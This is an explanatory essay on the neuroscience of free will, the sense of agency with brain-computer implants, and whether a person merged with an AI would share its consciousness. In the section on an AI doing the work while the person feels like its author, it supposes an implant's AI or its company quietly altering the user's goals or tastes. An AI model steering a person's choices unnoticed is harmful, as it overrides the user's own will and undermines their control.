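In Libet's experiments on spontaneous movements, brain activity began about a third of a second before people reported wanting to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act. Libet thought people still had time to consciously veto the movement, but *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) found that earlier brain activity also predicts decisions to hold back.

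The table also shows that the reports were inaccurate. The students said they had moved 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, which can't be right. When they timed a faint pulse to the hand instead, their reports were early by 47 milliseconds on average. Errors this small would not explain the gap, but Triggiani and colleagues cite larger differences between studies, with average reported times for the wish to move ranging from 74 to 355 milliseconds before the movement. They conclude that the clock method does not reliably measure when an intention begins.

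### Predicting a choice seven seconds ahead

A 2008 brain-imaging study, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, seemed to avoid the timing problem by finding a much longer gap. Chun Siong Soon, Marcel Brass and colleagues asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second, and participants reported which letter was showing when they decided. In nearly 89% of cases, they placed the decision within a second of the press.

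The researchers trained software to tell left choices from right ones using patterns of activity in small regions of the brain. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted the choice seven seconds before the reported decision. Scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity, so the neural activity may have come up to ten seconds before the decision.

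However, the predictions were only about 60% accurate, and guessing would have been right half the time. A left-or-right choice carries one bit of information. If the software is right 60% of the time for both buttons, its prediction supplies 1 − (−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or about 0.03 bits, which leaves roughly 97% of the uncertainty about which button the person will press.

Even this small signal may not come from an early decision. People trying to choose freely tend to avoid pressing the same button too often in a row, so their last few presses help predict the next. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, suggest that the software may have picked up traces of this pattern. Soon and colleagues say they checked that information did not carry over between trials. A slight preference for one button would also explain the result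 without any hidden decision. When the study appeared, Soon's team said in an idw press release (2008) that they did not know whether a person could still reverse a choice the brain had prepared.

Electrodes inside the brain allow better predictions. In recordings from twelve people, the activity of 256 neurons predicted an upcoming decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 0.7 seconds before the person reported making it.

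### The readiness potential as accumulated noise

Libet had assumed that the start of the readiness potential marked the start of a decision. Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that it comes mostly from random fluctuations. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. At each small step in time Δt, the activity x changes by

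Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, steady push from knowing that one is supposed to move sooner or later. The leak, k, pulls the activity, x, back down, more strongly the higher it gets. The last term adds noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step and c sets the size of the fluctuations. Without noise, x would climb to I/k, a little below the threshold, and stay there. With noise, x eventually crosses the threshold.

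The slow build-up then results from how researchers calculate the average. Suppose the water in a harbour rises and falls at random and occasionally spills over the quay. Anyone who averages the water-level records from the ten minutes before each spill will find a smooth rise, even though nothing had determined ten minutes earlier that the water would spill. The water also rose partway and fell back many times, but the average leaves out those occasions. Libet's method had the same gap, because it used only recordings that ended in a movement.

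Schurger and colleagues fitted the model to how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, it also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely. To test a new prediction, they repeated Libet's task with random clicks that told people to press a button at once. If activity is always fluctuating, some clicks will arrive when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond to those clicks quickly. The fastest third of responses did follow a build-up that began before the click, even though nobody could have known when the click would come.

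On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. The participants reported the urge to move at almost exactly that time, 152 milliseconds before, so the long unconscious lead that Libet found largely disappears.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) acknowledge in *Probing for intentions* that a model with a steady build-up at a varying speed fits much of the same data as Schurger's model. They tested whether the early readiness potential is related to awareness. People pressed a key when they liked, but a tone sometimes told them to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. Once the researchers separated out the trials in which people had been too late to stop, the readiness potential before the tone was no different when people said yes than when they said no. The early build-up therefore does not seem to mark the start of a conscious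 intention, and on Schurger's model it does not mark an unconscious decision either. People's answers were related to a different signal, a brain rhythm called beta, which tended to weaken over the motor cortex shortly before the tone when they said they had been preparing.

### Choices with consequences

Nobody has a reason to flick a wrist now rather than two seconds from now, so if random noise settles such choices, it may be because nothing else can. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices like this with choices that people had reasons to make. Eighteen people saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose one. In some rounds, their choice decided which charity would get $1,000. In others, both would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The display and the way of responding were the same in both kinds of round.

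People took 2.3 seconds on average to decide when the choice mattered and 1.0 second when it did not. Their consequential choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, compared with 52% for the arbitrary ones. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found none before the consequential ones.

The readiness potential was missing when people made consequential choices, so it can't be a general sign that the brain has already decided. But this does not show that consciousness made those choices. Other unconscious activity that the scalp electrodes missed, or that the researchers did not look for, could have come first.

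Libet's students made a conscious choice before any recording began, when they agreed to move their hands. *The performance of mind*, published in 2026, argues that their awareness lagged only on the exact timing of the movement. Similarly, a person who has decided to leave a party "soon" may not know why they stood up at 10:42, even though they consciously decided to go.

The evidence still supports the narrower claim that some brain activity that influences a simple movement comes before the person reports deciding to make it, and that an intention may sometimes exist before the person knows about it. In one experiment that Triggiani and colleagues review, software used brain activity to predict when people were about to move, and each prediction prompted a question about what they were thinking. In about 30% of cases, people said they had not been thinking of moving. The software's false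 alarm rate was 15%, which leaves perhaps 15% of cases in which the brain was preparing a movement that the person did not know about.

The same review mentions a brain-computer interface that read activity from the parietal cortex, an area involved in planning movements, and acted before its user was aware of intending to move. An implant could therefore act on a real intention before the person can approve it. But none of these studies shows that people choose a career, or even a charity, before they are aware of choosing.

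### Wegner's account of the feeling of willing

In his 2002 book *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, the psychologist Daniel Wegner drew partly on Libet's results to argue that people infer, rather than directly perceive, that their thoughts cause their actions. In his account, they make this inference when a thought comes just before an action, matches it, and has no obvious rival as the cause. If someone thinks "I'll switch on the light" and their hand then goes to the switch, they feel that they willed the movement, but Wegner argued that unconscious processes may have produced both the thought and the movement.

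In a 1999 experiment, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One of them secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The other heard the matching word through headphones thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop when they heard the word one or five seconds before it than at the other two times.

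Events after an action can also change when people think they intended it. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which researchers used a magnetic pulse to disturb a movement-planning area of the brain 200 milliseconds after people moved. The participants thought they had formed the intention to move earlier than they otherwise would have. In another experiment, people heard a tone shortly after pressing a button. The later the tone came, the later they thought they had formed the intention to press.

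These findings show that the feeling of willing an action can be wrong, but not that it usually is. Similarly, sight is mostly reliable even though a straight stick looks bent in water. Wegner's experiment was also unusual because two people shared one computer mouse and could easily be unsure who was moving it.

In another account, the feeling of control draws on the brain's command to the muscles, so it is more than a story the person makes up afterwards. When the brain sends the command, it also predicts what the movement should look and feel like. *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* explains that the person feels in control when the actual sensations match this prediction. The two accounts are compatible, and people may rely more on inference when the sensations are unclear.

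The philosopher Alfred Mele, who co-wrote the review by Triggiani and colleagues, objects that conscious intentions do affect behaviour. He points to studies in which people decide exactly when and where they will do something. In one, about nine in ten people who had made such a plan exercised the following week, compared with fewer than four in ten of the others. Wegner could answer that the brain processes behind the conscious plan caused the exercise, not the conscious plan itself. But people's conscious plans would still be a good guide to what they will do, so they would not be like passengers who don't know where they are going.

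### Feeling in control of an implant

The sense of agency is the feeling that you are the one causing an action. Brain implants give researchers a new way to test it, because a computer sits between the command and the movement and can change the result. *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments with a man whose spinal cord injury had paralysed his hands. An implant in his motor cortex picked up his attempts to open or close his hand or move his thumb. The system could then stimulate his forearm muscles to make the movement, show it on a virtual arm, or do both.

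In some trials, the computer was programmed to produce the opposite movement, such as closing his hand when he tried to open it. After each trial, he said whether he had felt in control.

| What he saw or felt | Trials in which he felt in control |
|---|---|
| Virtual arm made the right movement | 93.8% |
| Virtual arm made the opposite movement | 5.2% |
| His own hand made the right movement, unseen | 97.5% |
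| His own hand made the opposite movement, unseen | 8.8% |
| Hand right, virtual arm opposite | 68.9% |
| Virtual arm right, hand opposite | 52.2% |

He almost always noticed when the machine did the opposite of what he wanted. But when he saw one movement and felt another, he felt in control more than half the time, even though one of the two was wrong.

The stimulation also affected the signal from his brain. Before the hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Afterwards, it was closer to the movement the machine had made. A system that acts on a wrong guess might therefore change the brain activity it reads, making the guess look correct. The evidence comes from one very experienced user, so other people may respond differently.

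Errors that help the user are harder to notice. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) studied people who controlled a cursor by imagining movements. Their sense of agency fell when the cursor moved differently from what the decoder had read. But when the difference corrected an action they were controlling badly, it could stay high, and even rise as the correction grew.

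*Mine Works Better* reviews studies in which researchers faked some of a brain-computer interface's successes. In one, people controlled a robot through an interface that responded to 80% of their attempts, and they rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added fake successes to bring the rate up to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. In another study, people felt some agency without having any control. False encouragement helped poor users get better at producing the right brain signals, but it made good users worse.

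### "It became me"

Laboratory tests measure a feeling that lasts a few seconds. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six people with epilepsy who had lived with an implant that warned them of seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings to software that had learned the patient's patterns, and a handheld device displayed the risk. The implant only gave advice, so each patient decided how to respond.

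Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One said the device had at first been "like an alien", but over time "it was me, it became me". With it, she could bathe and bake safely, and she felt she could do anything. A fifth patient mostly ignored it. The sixth became depressed. Before the trial, she had not thought of herself as epileptic, but the device was "always beeping and always red", and it made her feel that she had no control over what she was going to do.

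The same implant therefore became part of one person and estranged another from herself. Each woman's view of her illness beforehand seems to have mattered. Gilbert and colleagues also mention a study of 17 people with deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The more alienated they had felt by their illness before the operation, the more estranged from themselves they felt after it.

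Neither woman's feeling is a good measure of how much control she had. The one who felt that the device had become her and the one who felt powerless both still had to read its warnings and act on them. Gilbert and colleagues also caution that an implant might change someone without their noticing, and interviews would not reveal such a change.

### How an AI could do the work while the person feels like its author

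Suppose a paralysed man wants tea. His implant detects that he is trying to reach, and an AI works out that he wants the cup, plans the path, moves a robotic arm and adjusts its grip. He thought of the cup just before the arm moved, the arm did what he had in mind, and he saw no other cause. This meets Wegner's conditions for feeling that he willed the action. The result also matches his prediction, so under the rival account he should feel in control too. As the AI gets better at guessing what he wants, fewer mismatches will show him how much it is doing.

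People can mistake a computer's changes to their typing for their own actions. In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly corrected some of the errors that skilled typists made and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and accept blame for the inserted errors, because they judged by what was on the screen. Yet their typing slowed after real mistakes, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted errors. An implant user whose muscles no longer move may lack some of the bodily signals that distinguished the typists' own errors from the inserted ones.

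In the tea example, the man's feeling is mostly accurate. He chose the cup, and the AI handled the reaching, much as his spinal cord and cerebellum once did. In the UCLA copilot study, this kind of help gave a paralysed participant more control over what happened to the blocks. The feeling is misleading when the AI also changes the goal. If he was undecided between tea and water and the arm went to the tea, he might conclude that he had wanted tea all along.

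People sometimes adopt choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the switch, and many explained their "choice" by describing features of the face they had rejected. If an AI slightly altered a person's choices, the person could explain them as their own in the same way, especially if they had only a weak preference to begin with.

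Asking the man whether he feels in control would therefore not settle whether he is. A better test is whether the outcome changes when his wishes do, for example whether the arm would have brought water if he had wanted it. Serino and colleagues could check this for simple movements because they told their participant which one to attempt. The same check would be much harder for goals that a person forms privately and that the AI may have helped to shape.

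### How an attached AI differs from a person's own unconscious

Even if the conscious mind controls less than people think, an AI would not necessarily be a safe substitute for the unconscious processes that control the rest. A person's unconscious has a different history from an AI's and a different stake in what happens to that person. It also has no owner and a narrower range of abilities.

A typist develops their skill through years of practice and mistakes, and learns how far to trust it. A new AI has no such history with its user. This difference matters only moderately, because time could reduce it. Casey Harrell used his speech decoder daily for about two years, which gave it time to adapt to him, and the epilepsy patient came to feel that a device she had once found alien was part of her. But a developer can replace an AI's software overnight, whereas a brain's habits usually change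 slowly enough for the person to adjust, so an AI that kept changing might never become familiar.

Unconscious processes also depend on the person's body, so a misjudged step that injures the person can affect them too. Thirst and tiredness arise in the same body that benefits from a drink or sleep. An AI on a distant server is unharmed if its user falls, which is a serious reason for caution about letting it choose goals. But sharing a body doesn't ensure that unconscious processes serve the person well. A craving for cigarettes depends on the smoker's lungs, yet satisfying it damages them, and a well-designed AI might protect the smoker's health better than the craving does. Developers would have to make the AI serve the person's interests, which evolution made unconscious processes do only roughly.

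The difference in range matters most to the passenger claim. The unconscious processes in these experiments guide a walk around a box, find a word or influence a choice between two buttons. There is little evidence that they can carry out a new plan lasting several hours without the person becoming aware of it. An AI agent can do that, and it can set many smaller goals along the way. Letting it do the typing would resemble what the brain already does, but letting it decide which letters to send, to whom and why would give it work that people now mostly do consciously. This difference will probably grow as AI improves, making the comparison with the brain's unconscious less reassuring.

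Finally, unlike a person's unconscious, the software in an implant may belong to a company. The company behind the seizure-warning implant ran out of money, and the woman who said it "became me" had to have it removed. A company that stayed in business could raise its prices, or adjust the software to favour a sponsor's products, and the user might experience the adjustment as a change in their own taste. Advertising already influences people in ways they don't notice, but it has to reach them through their eyes and ears, and they can look away. Dependence on a company is probably the strongest practical objection to merging with a commercial AI, but it would lose most of its force if people owned the software in their implants and nobody else could alter it.

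## Would the machine's part of a merged mind be conscious, or share the person's consciousness?

Nobody knows whether a machine can be conscious. But on most of the leading theories, even if an AI had experiences, a person linked to it through an interface like today's would not share them. For the person to share them, the link would have to run in both directions, reach the right parts of the brain and probably carry far more than commands and answers. The best clues about how much it would have to carry come from people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, and from a pair of twins whose brains are joined.

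Suppose an architect merges with an AI, and the AI calculates how her bridge will behave in a gale. The AI might do this without experiencing anything, like a pocket calculator. Or it might have a separate experience of its own, which she could no more feel than she can feel a colleague's headache. She and the AI might form one enlarged subject, in which case she would experience the calculation herself, as she now experiences doing a sum in her head. Or a larger mind might absorb her, and that mind, which would no longer be her, would experience both the calculation and the view from her window.

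The passenger claim assumes that the machine has either no experience or experience separate from the person's. If the architect became an enlarged subject, she would experience at least some of the work that was supposed to go on without her. If a larger mind absorbed her, she would no longer exist, so she could not be a passenger.

### Consciousness as broadcasting

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The brain's specialised processes, such as those that find words or guide a typist's fingers, mostly run unconsciously. In *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who favours a rival theory, described the workspace to Carroll as a blackboard that every process can read. When you notice a wasp on your sandwich, that information goes up on the blackboard, and the processes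 that handle memory, speech and planning can all use it. The theory proposes that the blackboard is a network of neurons with long connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Information gets onto it through a sudden surge of activity called ignition.

An attached AI would then be one more specialised process. The architect would not experience its calculation, but she would become conscious of the result once it reached her workspace. An AI with its own workspace could have a separate experience, if performing the right function is enough for consciousness. Koch rejects that assumption, though he says it dominates the AI industry.

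The architect and the AI would become one subject only if their two workspaces merged. Anything that entered the merged workspace would have to reach the processes on both sides within the fraction of a second that ignition takes. The interface would therefore need to read from and write to the brain's long-range network, which a motor implant does not do. It might not need enormous capacity, because a workspace holds very little at a time.

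If thousands of the AI's processes competed for one narrow workspace, the architect would experience the few conclusions that won and almost none of the work behind them, as she already does with her own brain. The premise that the person doesn't experience the machine's work could therefore stay largely true even if the two shared a single consciousness.

### Monitoring and feedback loops

Higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal did much to develop, distinguish being in a mental state from being aware of it. A driver deep in conversation may brake for a red light without being aware of seeing it. On these theories, the seeing becomes conscious when the brain also represents itself as seeing the light.

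The architect could then experience the AI's calculation if her brain represented the calculation as something she was doing. The link would not have to carry the calculation itself, since a short running summary might be enough if her brain treated it as introspection. Sharing would be easier to achieve on this theory than on any other, but also easier to fake, because the summary could arrive while the AI was doing something different. Higher-order theorists disagree about such cases, and some think a person who represents a nonexistent state still has the experience. An AI that monitored its own states in the right way might also have a separate experience, at least on versions of the theory that don't require a biological brain.

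In the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience depends on signals looping between brain areas, not on broadcasting or monitoring. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and Lamme thinks this sweep is unconscious. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. For the architect to share the AI's experience, the loops would have to pass through both her cortex and the machine for as long as the experience lasted. A decoder that reads her motor cortex and sends nothing back creates no such loop.

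A machine with its own recurrent loops might have a separate experience, or it might have none if the loops have to occur in living tissue. According to *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, Block counts recurrent processing among the biological theories. On that reading, a computer's loops would not be enough for consciousness.

### Integrated information and the maximum rule

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, makes the sharpest predictions about a merger. It identifies consciousness with information that a system integrates physically, not just functionally, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains. The theory's measure of integration is called phi (Φ). Roughly, you find the cut through a system that would make the least difference to how its parts affect one another, and phi is the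 size of that difference. Two unconnected computers have a phi of zero as a pair, because a cut between them changes nothing.

Many overlapping systems in one brain, such as the whole cortex, the cortex minus one neuron, or a single hemisphere, will have some phi. To avoid counting them all as minds, Tononi adds a rule that among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest phi, called a complex, is conscious. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that a brain could also contain minor complexes, separate from the main one, with a minimal consciousness of their own.

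To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the architect's brain has a phi of 100 and the machine, built from chips wired much like a brain, has a phi of 80. A thin link joins them, and because cutting it would change little, the joined system has a phi of only 5. The brain and the machine don't overlap and each scores higher than the whole, so each has a separate experience. Engineers then thicken the link. The architect keeps her separate experience even when the joined system's phi reaches 99. At 101, the whole scores highest, and because it contains both the brain and the machine, it becomes the only conscious system, a larger mind that has absorbed hers.

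Koch has described the same process with two human brains, in a thought experiment where a growing number of artificial fibres connects your brain to his. He told the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor in a conversation on Mind Matters (2025) that each person at first stays himself but starts to see what the other sees, as with augmented reality. Once the number of fibres passes a threshold, both people abruptly disappear and are replaced by a single mind with four hemispheres, two mouths and four arms. Koch writes in his 2019 book, as quoted by GeekWire, that "our death coincides with the birth of a new amalgamated über-mind".

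Koch expects nothing like this from an ordinary computer. Connecting one to your brain, he told GeekWire, would be like having a search engine in your head. He explained why to Carroll by comparing two simulated systems that always give the same output for the same input. One has four units that strongly affect one another. The other is a simple general-purpose computer of about 116 logic gates, set up to imitate the first. The four units have causal power as a whole, but the computer doesn't, and only small groups of its gates have a little. Koch attributes the difference to wiring. A transistor typically connects to two or three others, while a neuron, by his figures, can receive signals from 50,000 others and send them to 50,000 more.

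On integrated information theory, a computer would probably break down into many small parts rather than form a single conscious whole, whatever program it ran, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021). A silicon brain with the physical structure of a natural one would be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that simulating feedback loops on a computer that carries out instructions one at a time doesn't create the physical loops. On this theory, an AI in a data centre would therefore have at most negligible experience, however much data passed between it and the brain. Only a machine with brain-like hardware could have a separate consciousness or absorb the person's.

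The theory also has strange implications. Aaronson objects in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that, by its mathematics, a large enough error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a human being, even if the circuit were simple. In a 14-page reply, Tononi accepted that a large enough grid of simple parts would be conscious. Koch similarly thinks that once experiments on people have confirmed a theory, we should accept whatever it implies. But nobody can calculate phi for a whole brain, so nobody can say how many fibres it would take to bring two people past the threshold.

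### Consciousness and living bodies

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A program can move from one computer to another unchanged, but Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. He argues that the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry. He thinks emotion and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation, which may reach down to the metabolism of single cells. A data centre also controls its temperature, but unlike a living cell, it doesn't have to keep rebuilding itself to exist.

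If Seth is right, the AI has no experience for the architect to share through any link. She would be the only conscious part of the merged system, as the passenger claim usually assumes. Machines with living parts would complicate this. For example, the neurons in Neuralink's patented interface might eventually join the architect's conscious core, while the AI stayed outside it.

The argument's weak point is that nobody has shown which features of living things matter for consciousness, or why a machine couldn't have them. Seth treats the argument as a reason to doubt that AI on its present path will be conscious, and he does not claim to have proved that conscious AI is impossible.

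### Testing two of the theories against each other

A test that showed which theory was right would narrow the possibilities for a merger. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the two theories against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as passing. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data.

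The researchers wanted to know where the brain held the details that people were experiencing, and for how long. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on a screen for half a second, one second or one and a half. They watched for a few targets, so the researchers could separate activity related to the task from activity related to seeing. Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 people, magnetic sensors recorded brain activity in 102, and electrodes inside the head recorded it in 34 epilepsy patients.

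Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would hold these details and ignite twice, once when a picture appeared and again when it vanished. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would hold them and stay synchronised for as long as the picture lasted.

Both sides got some things right. Software could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrode recordings from the back of the cortex, and about 70% using those from the front. But the front recordings showed no sign of which way a face was turned, although people plainly saw it. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two predicted surges, even though many responded when a picture appeared. Integrated information theory did better on duration, since activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back lasted as long as the picture. But the researchers did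 not find the sustained synchrony the theory predicted, and they regard its absence as the most direct challenge to the theory.

The results also bear on theories that were not being tested. Some higher-order theorists think that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, so the details missing there count against their view too. Recurrent processing theorists also expect to find conscious content at the back of the cortex, where it was found.

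The test is less informative about a merger than it sounds, though, because it mostly concerned where in the human brain each mechanism is supposed to be. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could move the mechanism to another part of the brain and keep the core of the theory. Predictions about machines depend on that core, which concerns whether broadcasting or physical causal structure makes a system conscious. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe how they will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Those tests should give finer recordings but will leave that question open too.

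### What happens when surgeons divide a brain

Surgery offers more direct evidence about what joins two streams of experience. The brain's hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres. Surgeons occasionally cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, the patients seem normal in daily life and don't complain of losing half their vision.

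In experiments, however, information given to one hemisphere doesn't reach the other. If "hot" appears on the left of a screen and "dog" on the right, a patient says only "dog", because the left hemisphere controls speech and receives the right side of the scene. When asked to use the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, to draw what was there, the patient draws a fire. Patients don't combine the two words and report a hot dog. Sometimes the two sides conflict. Koch's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a woman who held up two fingers when asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her other hand then reached across and forced the fingers down.

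Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, concluded that cutting the main connections between the brain's hemispheres leaves two conscious minds in one skull. His team showed photographs to the right hemisphere of a 21-year-old patient, who gave a thumbs-up to Churchill and a thumbs-down to Hitler. He also gave a thumbs-down to a photograph of himself, but with a sheepish grin. In tests like this, the emotion quickly reached the speaking hemisphere, probably through the brainstem, and changed the patient's tone of voice. But the patient could only say things like "something nice", without knowing what the picture showed.

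A narrow link can therefore pass on a mood without conveying what caused it. Sperry left open whether one experience had spread across both hemispheres or the signal had started a second, similar experience in the other hemisphere. The same question would apply to any feeling an implant carried between a person and a machine.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the idea that split-brain patients have two minds. The two patients they studied could indicate an object's location anywhere in view, by speaking or with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto concluded that cutting the connection between the hemispheres had divided their perception but left one conscious agent. Critics replied that one hemisphere might have passed information to the other, for example through a small movement that both could detect.

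Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, looked for this unity in three more patients with a fully cut corpus callosum and did not find it. When someone touched one of patient TJ's fingers, she correctly showed the place with the thumb of the same hand all 26 times. When she had to show the matching place on her other hand, she was right 4 times out of 30, no better than guessing. When the researchers put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing.

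These results weaken Pinto's evidence but don't refute his conclusion. They show that information didn't cross from one hemisphere to the other, but one person can also fail to combine two pieces of information. Inferring two separate experiences from that requires a theory of consciousness, and Pinto and Sperry disagree about the theory.

### One centimetre of fibres

In a fourth patient, BT, the surgeon had to stop early and left about a centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum uncut. Bekir and colleagues expected BT to be able to combine what he saw on the left and right, but not what he felt with each hand. But when they tested him about six years after the operation, he showed no sign of disconnection on any test. He matched touches across his hands 10 times out of 10, and named four of the five objects placed in his left hand.

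*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, reports brain scans of patients from the same group. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated even with a centimetre of fibres left. Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, thinks that BT's brain rerouted signals through the surviving fibres. But in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), he says he doesn't know whether unified consciousness is all or nothing, or whether it needs some critical number of fibres.

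BT is a single patient, and nobody tested him in the first years after the operation. Some earlier patients who kept the same part of the corpus callosum showed gaps when researchers tested them within months. If BT's brain did adapt, the time a link has been in place may matter as much as its width, which would favour a lasting merger over a brief one. But BT's hemispheres had developed as one brain and worked together for more than twenty years, whereas an AI and a human brain would start with no shared history and quite different ways of representing the world.

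### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, have separate brains that connect at the thalamus, a relay station deep inside the head. Zohny and Savulescu's *When Two Become One* summarises reports that each twin can describe what the other's eyes see, tell where someone is touching the other, and move some limbs that the other's brain controls. Krista also reportedly reacts to foods she dislikes when Tatiana eats them. The twins say they talk to each other silently, but Zohny and Savulescu know of no experiment that has tested this.

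Much of the public evidence comes from the family and journalists, not controlled studies. Better experiments could establish what information passes between the twins, but they couldn't directly show whether a pain that both report is one pain or two.

If the reports are accurate, the twins don't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes. They are two people with different preferences, so neither has absorbed the other, but they may share some sensations. A person and a machine might likewise share a little experience and keep the rest separate. Egnor raised the twins with Koch as a natural experiment. According to Koch's theory, they can remain two people only if the phi of the joined brains is lower than that of each brain alone, and nobody has measured these values.

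Zohny and Savulescu also suggest that whether a person survives a merger could depend on how fast it happens. Someone whose memories and character blended with another's overnight might cease to exist, while someone who changed in the same way over many years might remain the same person. Koch would presumably reply that going slowly only delays the threshold, because the last few fibres make the difference.

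### Watanabe's test

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, thinks the only way to find out whether a machine is conscious is to connect it to a human brain. He took the idea from Sperry's split-brain patients (*Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, 2014). If each hemisphere can support its own stream of experience, an artificial hemisphere might support one too.

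The University of Tokyo's *Research and Development of Machine Consciousness* proposes replacing one hemisphere of a person's brain with a machine. Each natural hemisphere handles half of the visual field. Watanabe argues that if the person still experienced both halves, the machine must be producing visual consciousness. The interface would be unlike any in use. Surgeons would cut the three bundles of fibres that connect the hemispheres and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the sheet, so that it could read signals from them and send signals back in great detail.

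An ordinary visual implant could not test whether a machine is conscious, because the brain would produce the picture from the implant's signals. Watanabe proposes copying the natural connections between the hemispheres, which don't send a complete, detailed picture across. Any fine detail in the machine's half of the scene would then have to come from experience in the machine.

The test depends on the person noticing whether half the scene is missing, and split-brain patients don't notice. Someone with an unconscious machine for a right hemisphere might not notice either. Researchers could ask for details from the machine's side, but if the machine sends exactly the signals that a natural hemisphere would send, the remaining hemisphere will respond exactly as before, and the person will describe a full and vivid scene whether or not the machine experiences anything. According to integrated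 information theory, a hemisphere simulated on an ordinary computer would pass the test without being conscious.

Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, calls the method "seeing for ourselves". It might well convince the person who tried it, but everyone else would have only that person's report, which the machine would have helped to produce.

### How wide the link would have to be

An interface can transmit a decision without transmitting any of the experience behind it. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, which Zohny and Savulescu describe, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a block should turn. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, and magnetic pulses to the visual cortex conveyed it to a third person, who could act on it without seeing the game.

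The fibres between the hemispheres carry far more information. Zheng and Meister estimate that a neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, which allows a rough comparison.

| Link | Fibres or electrodes | Approximate neural capacity, in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Casey Harrell's speech implant | 256 | 2,600 |
| Narrowest band that integrated the hemispheres in animals (Sperry) | several hundred thousand | 3 million |
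| BT's remaining centimetre | perhaps 20–30 million | 200–300 million |
| Whole corpus callosum | 200 million | 2 billion |

The figures assume one neuron per electrode, 300,000 fibres for the animals, and fibres spread evenly along a corpus callosum seven to ten centimetres long. They could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but Harrell's implant has less than a thousandth of the capacity of the narrowest natural band, and it works in only one direction. Its capacity is still plenty for the four or so bits per second that his speech conveys.

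Capacity alone would not join two experiences either. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, about three times the estimate for the narrowest band, but watching television does not merge a person's mind with the television. The difference probably lies in what the fibres connect. The fibres of the corpus callosum run in both directions between areas of cortex that continually affect each other, and the whole brain has developed around them. Musk's argument that a fast enough link would make an AI part of the person leaves this out, since even a link a million times faster could still work more like an optic nerve.

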